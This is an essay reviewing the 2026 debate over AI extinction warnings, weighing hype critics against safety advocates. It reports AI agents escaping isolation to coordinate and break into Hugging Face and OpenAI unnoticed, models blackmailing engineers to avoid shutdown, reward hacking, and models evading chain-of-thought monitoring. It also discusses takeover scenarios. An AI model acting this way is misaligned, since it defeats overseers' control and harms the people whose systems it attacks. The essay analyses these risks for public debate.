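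Ball also objects to the idea of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the companies' name for a machine that matches people at any cognitive task. He says its proponents tend to leave out empathy and emotional intelligence. What remains is a "grab-bag" of abilities that engineers may be able to build and customers may want to buy, but he considers it scientifically meaningless as an account of human intelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander answers this sort of argument in a letter to another sceptic, the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander points out that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that if this continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. A system that is superb at hacking and planning could also do great damage without being general in any sense Ball would accept, though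 he may well be right that AGI is a poor scientific concept.

The most systematic evidence that the warnings rest on weak assumptions is *AI going rogue?*, a review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals for work on AI and existential risk. The search returned 233 results, of which 81 remained after they removed duplicates and irrelevant papers. At least two of the reviewers read each remaining paper. They examined the papers' definitions of AI, their methods for arriving at dates and probabilities, and their assumptions about the world in which AI develops.

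Many of the papers treat AI as a rival to humans and measure its progress by games and benchmarks, from which they generalise too freely. Many also assume that AI will become conscious or sentient, usually without explaining how, and in doing so shift from discussing AI to discussing AGI. The papers often calculate probabilities, which Bareis and colleagues argue make guesswork look precise and turn authors into "experts". Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, data centres and politics that any future AI depends on. One exception is by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that runaway growth in machine intelligence would hit physical limits and diminishing returns to research. The review ends with questions for readers of AI catastrophe forecasts, such as whether a forecast mentions material constraints and whether its author stands to gain.

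These are good questions, and the finding about missing material constraints is damaging. The finding about consciousness matters less, because the usual argument for loss of control doesn't assume that AI is conscious. Hinton's argument about subgoals requires only a system that plans well. The 81 papers are also an odd sample of the worry. One is a theological essay on governing "evil machines", and another proposes humanoid robots as humanity's heirs. The search didn't cover the blogs, books and company reports where safety advocates make much of their case. Bareis and colleagues admit that indexed journals don't contain every scientific view, though they mainly have in mind critics who publish elsewhere. They conclude that AI catastrophe is better described as a "wishful worry" than as a plausible future that policymakers must prioritise. But catastrophe could still be plausible even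 if these papers argue for it badly.

The review also credits Andreessen, among others, with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. Including him is a mistake, because he calls the idea that AI will kill everyone a category error. The mistake is easy to make for anyone who thinks that boosters and "Doomers" are really the same people.

### Khlaaf's demand for falsifiable claims

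Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she told CNN. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Andreessen made much the same demand in 2023, but Khlaaf also makes an engineering argument. An AI could not simply log in to a nuclear arsenal, she says, because the facilities are "air-gapped", or physically cut off from the public internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive.

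Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, made a similar argument about engineered plagues. He argued that having a design for a virus is not enough to make one, because each step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. Instructions for chemical weapons are already on the internet, he said, but the weapons are rare because laws and controls on materials work. He wants legislators to insist on a chain of physical evidence.

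Soares replied that the details don't matter, because an AI that had repeatedly improved itself would find methods people can't foresee. He said it could "start from almost nothing" and end up with its own weapons, or better ones. Safety advocates often compare this to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, where you can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat you. The comparison is a fair answer to someone who demands the exact method, but it is less convincing about the physical world, where an AI may lack materials, laboratories or time. Any obstacle a critic names can be dismissed by supposing that the AI is clever enough to get round it, which Xing calls "handwaving".

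Larsen replies more concretely that people already ask AI which laboratory experiments to run, so a smarter system might trick one of them into making and releasing a virus. Stuxnet rather supports him, since the air gap held until the worm crossed it on a drive.

Hubinger's estimate can't meet Khlaaf's standard directly. If the chance of extinction within ten years were 10%, humanity would survive nine times out of ten, so survival would not show that he was wrong, and if everyone died, nobody could record that he had been right to worry. Other parts of the argument are easier to test. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the AI Futures Project, where Larsen works, expects an AI able to match an AI company's researchers in 2027. If none exists by the start of 2028, that forecast will have failed. People can also observe whether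 models disobey instructions or get past safeguards. No such test exists for the final step, from a system nobody controls to the death of everybody, which is the step Khlaaf and Xing challenge most strongly.

### The harms left out, and who keeps power

The dangers Ball lists include floods of junk content, stolen intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres, lost jobs and the power of the companies. Gebru adds discrimination by algorithms and decisions that nobody can explain, in remarks reported in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. All of these can happen without superintelligence. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and policy at University College London, writes that regulation built around "a future fantasy" neglects "the hard work of governing the technology in front of us".

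Gebru remembers asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI instead of climate change. He told her that climate change would not kill everyone, but AI could. The hype critics object to this standard because almost no existing harm would deserve much attention under it.

But several of them accept one of the safety advocates' two main fears, catastrophic misuse. Ball says malicious people could use AI to disrupt essential internet services and perhaps to help build bioweapons, though he thinks building bioweapons may be hard in practice. Bode cites bioweapons and attacks on energy grids, and thinks the alarm about automated hacking is largely genuine. They object to the other fear, loss of control, and to accounts that blame the software rather than the people who own it.

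Gebru talks mainly about those people in Duran's podcast interview *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026). She thinks predictions of utopia and of apocalypse carry the same coded message, that AI will save the world if "the good guys" control it and destroy it if anyone else does. She connects the recent warnings with the stock-market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning and the defence contracts they want, but then says the companies are now using the danger as an excuse not to list. If a warning is self-serving whether or not the company goes public, it is hard to see what could count against the charge. Khlaaf's demand applies here too.

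The insiders' best reply to the marketing charge is that they say worse things in private. In Coxon's account, executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. If the warnings were marketing, they would presumably be stronger in public than in private. The insiders have a stake in being believed, but they are at least in a position to know, and some critics of the industry accept their account. Wennerberg declines to judge the predictions but takes the researchers to be sincere. At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. Marx calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that serves to hype the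 companies' products.

Other hype critics make arguments that hold even if the warnings are sincere. Days after Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Musk had all called for slower development, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that such talk is convenient for them whatever they believe. She found it suspicious that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The executives also spoke in the week after Coxon's thread, which explains the timing at least as well. Knowing their motives would not show whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms or raise investment, but researchers can measure both effects.

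Her point about convenience still holds. A government that sees AI mainly as a looming catastrophe will turn for advice to the few companies that understand it, and Gebru worries that treating AI as a matter of national security takes decisions about it out of public debate. In *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and Hanna complain that when American voters rejected many data centres in the November elections, leading Democrats responded by moving closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" groups, which the hosts call grifters. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that even opponents of AI may be helping the companies if they protest against "AI" as though it were a single agent.

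### Gary Marcus

People often group the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with Bender and Gebru because he has argued for years that language models are unreliable and oversold, but he takes the risks of AI seriously and expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) defends Coxon against false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and an unsupported suggestion that he was a Democratic operative. Marcus values Coxon's thread as testimony about what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think, and it disturbs him that they believe their work could kill everyone and have found reasons to carry on. In an earlier reaction, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he called Coxon's account plausible but said it exaggerated what AI would do soon.

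He rejects the prediction of human extinction by 2030. Even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and couldn't be unplugged, he says, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every last human, and he has never seen a safety advocate do this with any sophistication. He thinks safety advocates know nothing about how wars work and underestimate people. The best attempt he knows of is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He likes it as a call to arms but finds its account of how everyone dies weak.

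This is a good objection to the word "all", but a much weaker one to concern about loss of control. Loss of control would be a catastrophe even if a billion people survived it, and humanity could permanently lose its say over the future without dying out.

Marcus also accuses safety advocates of helping the companies they fear. In March 2026 he argued (*How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*) that their announcements of imminent, world-changing AI gave its makers free publicity and made governments want it. His example is Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, who turned to Altman when Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's models for mass surveillance and for drones with no human in the loop. Altman signed a weaker contract. Marcus says only that the hype was "perhaps in part" responsible, and that caution seems right, since a defence secretary has many other reasons to want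 powerful software. If he is right, though, even sincere warnings can help promote AI companies.

### What 2026 has overtaken

The hype critics' claims that AI's capabilities are weak have not held up well. In 2023, New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* called it astonishing that a chatbot could write usable code, but said it was hard to imagine AI replacing human developers any time soon. By March 2026, software companies were announcing layoffs, and Singal's *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques* accused left-wing critics of denying abilities that he saw every day in his own work. In his later *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, he describes a large and growing share of programmers who no longer write programs and instead supervise AI agents that do.

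Ball wrote in October that AI's real successes come from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That was a reasonable summary a few years ago, but general-purpose models now write software and produce new mathematics. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, Gebru says OpenAI uses the mathematics to impress ordinary people and spread a false story about superintelligence. The company surely enjoys the publicity, but the proofs are correct, and a system that only rearranged familiar phrases would be unlikely to find them.

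As late as September, TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* maintained that AI "cannot reason", has no memory and has no model of the world. It attributed the July break-in at Hugging Face to terrible security and a simulation of thought that copied hacker games. The security does seem to have been terrible, but even if the agents were only simulating thought, they got into a real network. Singal recounts that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, coordinated, and broke into both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it. Bender and Hanna could say in 2025 that there was no evidence for extinction scenarios. There is now some evidence for the early steps, though none that a system could cause extinction.

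The simplest version of the hype argument fails if AI isn't weak, because some of the companies' boasts are then true. The rest of the case holds up better. Coxon still has no special knowledge of epidemics or war, and Khlaaf and Xing still have no checkable account of the last step. Some present harms don't require impressive technology, since a biased or error-prone system can wrongly refuse someone medical care because it works badly. Job losses and concentrated power get worse as the technology improves, so critics who worry about them have little reason to insist that it doesn't work. Stilgoe's advice to govern the technology in front of us doesn't depend on AI being weak either, and since July that technology has included agents that can break into another company without their own developer noticing.

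## The case that the warnings are justified

Safety advocates regard the Hugging Face break-in as a small example of what they have been predicting. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, told reporters in October 2026 that such incidents had so far done "very small-scale harms". But with much more powerful systems, he said in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, "you might see irreversible harms". Most versions of the argument rest on four premises:

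1. AI systems may come to exceed people at most tasks.
2. Nobody can yet reliably set such a system's aims, or check what they are.
3. Competition leaves developers less time for testing.
4. Some mistakes would be permanent.

### The evidence for the premises

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) expects AI to overtake people because AI companies are training it to do their research. He argues that once AI can do all of that research, each improvement will produce more and better AI systems that do research, which will make the next improvement sooner. He calls the evidence very uncertain, but says that if this feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and chip shortages, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

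By November, an OpenAI Foundation board member thought a sustained acceleration was about two-thirds likely, up from an even chance two months earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI had done fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year before, and now did about 40%. He also pointed to October's burst of AI mathematics and asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in AI research, which is messier and needs more computing power but attracts far more money (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). AI research still needs people, though. In a blog post covered by Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote that someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents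 completed.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), explains why it is hard to give AI good aims. He says AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step on a vast amount of computing power to produce a system whose overall behaviour they can't fully explain. They have two main ways of giving it good values. One is to reward it for behaving well during training, which works on average but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. Pachocki notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to a rule against manipulating people while doing other things that plainly went against what OpenAI had taught them. The other way is to have the model learn from examples of good conduct. But if developers then train it hard enough on difficult goals, it can learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to support whatever achieves the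 goal. Nautilus describes a much simpler failure. OpenAI trained a model to score points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to spin in circles hitting bonus targets, never finishing a race.

OpenAI checks a model's aims mainly by monitoring its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training rewards only the result, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in that reasoning. Pachocki says this check is getting weaker. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company has to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

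Competition matters because better methods would take time. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing down, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They presumably did not expect their employers to slow down alone. Investors are pushing the other way. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that wants to build self-improving AI, raised $650 million, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

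*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss of control on one scale for how many people it harms and how badly, and on another for how hard it is to interrupt. Christiano fears a permanent loss of control, at the far end of both scales. In the first of his three Hinton Lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth. He says anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, and that human self-determination would end even if they didn't.

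This premise has the least direct evidence. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) cites RAND Corporation researchers who concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if AI became part of the decision chain. In their bioweapon scenario, people carried out the attack using AI as a tool. Jacob Coxon himself has admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

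### Which premises the critics reject

Hype critics such as Emily Bender and Philip Ball mostly doubt that AI is on course to surpass people. Yann LeCun doubts that language models are, though he is trying to build something better. Marc Andreessen accepts that AI will be enormously capable but denies that it can have aims of its own. LeCun is confident that engineers can fix each failure before the next one, which amounts to denying that mistakes would be permanent. Heidy Khlaaf, Eric Xing and Gary Marcus ask how software would physically kill everyone. Their question is a stronger objection to predictions of extinction than to the fourth premise. Hardly anyone denies that AI developers are competing. The hype critics blame the companies for the competition, and Andreessen wants America to win it.

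Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, objects that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of ifs, and that if any one of them fails there is no apocalypse. Each if does lower the total probability, but it may not lower it very far. If someone gives a 60% chance to AI that far exceeds people, 60% to its then having the wrong aims, and 60% to the result then being permanent, the chance of all three is about 22%. To get the total below 1%, they would have to give each step only about one chance in five, or be almost sure that a particular step fails. Some critics are that sure, but they need a strong argument about that step, which the number of steps doesn't provide.

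### How likely they think it is

Safety advocates disagree a good deal among themselves. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to halt the work worldwide. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that a machine with a fixed objective is dangerous whenever people have specified that objective wrongly. He wants engineers to build machines that are unsure what people want and therefore let people correct them. Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains the world without acting in it.

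Dario Amodei also warns of catastrophe but objects to how the pessimists argue. In January 2026 he criticised "doomerism" for its exaggerated language, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). He also accused the pessimists of assuming, without saying so, that a powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On the adolescence of technology* replied that this claim was "a carefully argued conclusion".

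Geoffrey Hinton disagrees with LeCun partly because of how language models already behave. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he mentions models that tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. After hearing Christiano say that a takeover could come within 18 months, he called the prospect terrifying and said he would repeat it to a group of government leaders, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* counts the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic among those who take such fears seriously. The best-known estimates do not all measure the same thing:

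| Who and when | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% | La Nouvelle Tribune |
| Hinton, July 2025 | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | 20% | Digital Watch |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% | Hindustan Times |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% | Christiano's statement |
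| Geoffrey Irving, September 2026 | Everyone dies because of superintelligence | Mostly through actions in the next few to 10 years | About 50% | Nautilus |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers build as fast as they can | Not stated | About a coin flip | Christiano and Wiblin |

Christiano's coin-flip estimate applies only if the industry takes the fastest and easiest route, and he hopes the real figure is much lower. In the same lecture, he said that the risk over three years is "high", and that it remains "exceptionally high" even with realistic action by governments. That sounds worse than September's 15%, although he gave no new number. He says that nobody has a quantitative model or a reference class (a set of similar past cases) from which to calculate one, so every figure is somebody's opinion. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects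 his own estimate to stay between 10% and 90% until humanity either gets through safely or doesn't.

These opinions are also not independent, since Hinton is plainly influenced by Christiano. Christiano's change of mind seems more informative than any of the numbers. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. For years he was the main optimist in arguments with Yudkowsky.

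### Two calls to slow down

Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on 6 September 2026, two days before Coxon resigned. He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

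Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay arguing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). In January he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) gives two reasons for his change of position. AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the summer's swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

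Amodei's plan has three steps. First, Anthropic alone gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own risk staff, including office badges and company laptops. The evaluators may publish their findings, and Anthropic may black out only passages that are sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons. Next, democratic countries would agree on common standards for their AI companies. Finally, they would coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's, though he doubts that this will work. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed with him. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya replied that the essay was a case for concentrating power in Anthropic.

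Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* quotes him. But he would slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. If that lead is shorter than a year, he can't get the extra time without an agreement with China, which he doubts is possible. This is partly why he wants to lengthen the lead by keeping advanced chips out of China.

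### Why they think dismissal is dangerous

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collects dozens of names that critics have given to people who worry about AI and to their ideas, including "technopanic", "fearmongers" and "nerd Apocalypse". He objects mainly because he thinks such dismissal keeps money and effort away from safety research. That would do harm even if superintelligence were far off, because learning to make it safe could take longer than building it. Waiting for clear proof may also leave no time to act. He writes that climate change raises temperatures by a few degrees in a century, whereas a sudden jump to superintelligence would be like a rise of 100 degrees in a week.

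He classifies the sceptics by what he takes to be the source of their doubt. Some have no training in AI safety, or are AI researchers whose expertise lies elsewhere. Some are sceptics by profession. Others haven't read the literature, have met only weak versions of the argument, or stand to lose money or status if AI is dangerous. He then sorts their objections into six groups:

- priorities, such as the claim that superintelligence is too far off to matter
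- technical objections, including LeCun's point that a drive for self-preservation has to be programmed in
- doubts about whether safety research can achieve anything
- ethical objections, such as the view that smarter beings deserve to win
- objections he considers biased
- a miscellaneous group, which includes the hope that regulation will take care of it

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, from politicised scepticism, which has some other purpose. Tobacco companies had promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to delay regulation, and fossil fuel interests later did the same with global warming. Baum thought AI companies might copy them, because they would have large profits to protect, the subject is inherently uncertain, and there are plenty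 of sincere sceptics to quote. But he judged that most scepticism about superintelligence at the time was honest.

The obvious objection to comparing sceptics with deniers is that it assumes what safety advocates have to prove, since a denier rejects something already established. Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", but he finds this consensus chiefly in the AI safety community, which people tend to join because they are worried. He discounts most other AI researchers as the "wrong experts", and he lists the claim that most of them aren't worried among the biased objections. This leaves almost nobody whose disagreement could count as evidence against the consensus. Yet he himself quotes a 2009 panel of AI experts who doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. A later survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*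 (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), classifies the doubts "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that they are mistaken.

Researchers studying tobacco could count lung cancers among smokers, while those studying AI takeover have no cases to count. Tobacco companies' internal documents also later showed that executives had known of the danger while denying it in public. By contrast, some executives at frontier AI companies warn about the danger in public, and there is no sign that LeCun secretly agrees with them. Yampolskiy partly concedes the difference. He says "skepticism" is a reasonable word when the subject is systems that don't exist yet, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test such systems.

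The comparison is fairer for some of the four premises than for others. People have now observed AI agents disregarding their developers' limits, so denying that this sometimes happens would mean rejecting evidence. But doubting that such agents could permanently overpower humanity is ordinary disagreement about a forecast. The objection does not affect Baum's warning, because a company could use doubt as a political tool even if the doubt turned out to be correct.

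### Why people who believe this still build AI

Coxon says that people who warn about AI keep building it because they are in a race and have not really taken in what is at stake. The race alone can explain a lot. A company may think that racing is dangerous but that losing to a careless rival is worse, so it will keep building while wishing that somebody would stop everyone at once. Building AI therefore isn't good evidence that the fear is fake, but a company in this position ought to want binding rules. Anthropic does ask for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones.

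Amodei says that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. He says Anthropic has therefore "sought a middle way" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*, 2026). He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The weakness of this approach is that any company can claim to follow it. Each new careful developer also adds a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

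Pachocki gives a different reason. He says powerful AI is needed to defend against other people's AI. But the defensive AI has to be aligned, and he says nobody has solved alignment. He proposes an automated AI researcher to work on the problem. A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) objects that this means using something nobody understands to solve the problem of not understanding it, but grants that scientists have sometimes learned from tools they didn't yet understand.

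He also argues that safety research and general progress go together, citing training on human feedback and monitoring chains of thought. But Hinton says that training on human feedback, Christiano's technique, made it possible to release chatbots to the public and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google, so a method meant to make AI safer also sped up the race.

Finally, Pachocki says OpenAI concentrates on self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that, on the day Pachocki called for a slowdown, the company reported that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. In *An Alien Mind*, the safety advocate Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) admires Pachocki's candour but highlights his remark that OpenAI could have made its models better at mathematics and instead gave priority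 to self-improvement and automated alignment research. If a company can choose which abilities to develop, competition does not determine all its decisions. The influence a company gains by staying at the frontier is worth having only if someone eventually uses it to slow development.

Christiano no longer builds models, but he faced the same question when he joined the OpenAI foundation's board in September. A commenter on his statement wrote that AI companies had "heavily captured" the field of AI safety, and that he was now committing himself not to speak frankly about them. Christiano had already written that joining was not an endorsement and that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is hard at present. He said in November that three researchers from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had spent weeks at Anthropic going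 through private data and reached a conclusion similar to his about the pace of progress, but could not publish the results.

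## The claim that safety advocacy is a status game

People who warn about AI often gain from doing so, even if all they gain is the admiration of others who share their fear. Some critics think these rewards explain the warnings better than the arguments about superintelligence do. People often confuse this charge with three others: that the movement is a religion, that rich donors keep it going, and that it expresses an objectionable ideology.

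### The most important work in the world

Maciej Ceglowski, a web developer, made the status charge outright in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016. In the published text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), he separates "inside" arguments, which assess a claim on its merits, from "outside" arguments, which consider the people making it. He gives the example of robed strangers who come to your door and tell you that a UFO will arrive in two years. Even if you can't answer their arguments, he says, you should suspect a cult because they live in a remote compound and speak in unison.

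Ceglowski makes most of his inside arguments through jokes. He argues that Stephen Hawking could not talk his cat into a carrier, so being cleverer than another creature doesn't guarantee control over it. Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a chip again, because what people can do depends on a whole civilisation. His outside arguments are about how the belief affects the people who hold it. If AI will decide the fate of trillions of future minds, then working on it matters more than working on malaria, war or anything else. Ceglowski thinks this gives believers comic-book ethics, in which a few lone heroes save the universe, and fills his industry with rich men who think they are Batman. He adds that among enthusiasts, more outlandish ideas about AI risk give a person more credibility, because they show the courage to follow an argument all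 the way to its conclusion.

Safety advocacy could easily become a status game in a field without experiments, because people can build a reputation on bold speculation that nothing can prove wrong. Ceglowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the time. That was a fair description in 2016, but researchers can now test whether a model deceives its overseers or breaks out of a sandbox, so a bold guess can be proved wrong. The argument also relies less on grandiose claims than it did. Ceglowski objected to multiplying tiny probabilities by astronomical numbers of future people, but Evan Hubinger estimates the risk at more than 10% within a decade, and most of the people it concerns are already alive.

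The talk also opens with an example that counts against judging from the outside. In 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire, which Ceglowski calls a legitimate concern. But they were a small group of very clever people in a remote compound, worrying that their own invention might end the world, and anyone going by appearances would have dismissed their worry. A calculation settled the matter, and Ceglowski says the physicists could trust it because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. He thinks nobody understands minds nearly so well, which is a reason to distrust both confident predictions of doom and confident reassurance.

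### Religion, donors and ideology

Ceglowski calls belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". He says it lets atheists have a God by imagining that they will build one, or the Devil if they make a programming mistake. In his account, believers have to act at once, and they need money. He counts four ways superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal, including medical nanotechnology and backup copies in a simulated world. The comparison still circulates, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended his talk in June.

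The promise of immortality fits the futurist Ray Kurzweil, one of Ceglowski's examples, much better than it fits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everybody. Their message has the urgency of a religion and casts a few people as saviours, but the same is true of a campaign to stop an epidemic. The resemblance justifies little beyond asking how believers treat doubters and failed prophecies.

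Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who applied the idea of a technopanic to AI, focuses on who funds safety advocacy. In Techdirt's *2024*, she describes a top-down movement built by a few billionaires, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and, until his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried. She counts $1.6 billion in funding and hundreds of organisations. She quotes Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, who said "Like all cults, it's recruiting", and an article about the movement's own mistakes, which lists "favoring people who are concerned about AI risk for jobs and grants".

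The donors belong to or support two overlapping movements. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Rationalists, whose movement grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong, try to improve people's reasoning. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt complains that journalists quote warnings without mentioning either movement. She recalls a reporter who attended a rationalist workshop in 2016, where a participant said that self-help was only the gateway and the real goal was to save the world. She wants journalists to report in every frightening story who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it, and who pays for the work.

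Those are reasonable questions, and they would improve stories about optimists as well. But Weiss-Blatt is mainly describing influence. She shows that people who fear AI can find paid work among others who fear it, not that they adopted the fear to get the work. The donors are harder still to explain this way, since giving money away doesn't make them richer. The simplest explanation is that they believe the warnings. Her total also needs to be read with care, because by her own figures about two-fifths of it is one gift of cryptocurrency, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, converted into $665 million.

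*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and publications, offers some evidence against the view that a few donors run the field. It finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and that investors seeking a return have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. It also finds that grants don't predict very well what people study. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, received about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would suggest. But frontier companies also fund a good deal of interpretability research, so the grant total omits some of the money spent on it.

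Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) argue in *The TESCREAL bundle* that the same ideologies inspire both the race to build artificial general intelligence and the fear of what it might do. The acronym covers seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to people who outgrow their biology or spread through space, and longtermism gives great weight to the welfare of people in the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics.

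Much of the history supports Gebru and Torres, since many early safety advocates were transhumanists and several founders of AI companies read the same authors. But their account explains the present alarm of only some people. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became afraid after careers in neural networks, and people can object to dying within ten years without holding any theory about the far future. Gebru and Torres also don't accuse anyone of chasing status. They criticize an ideology, which people can hold sincerely even if it is a bad one.

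### Signalling and moral grandstanding

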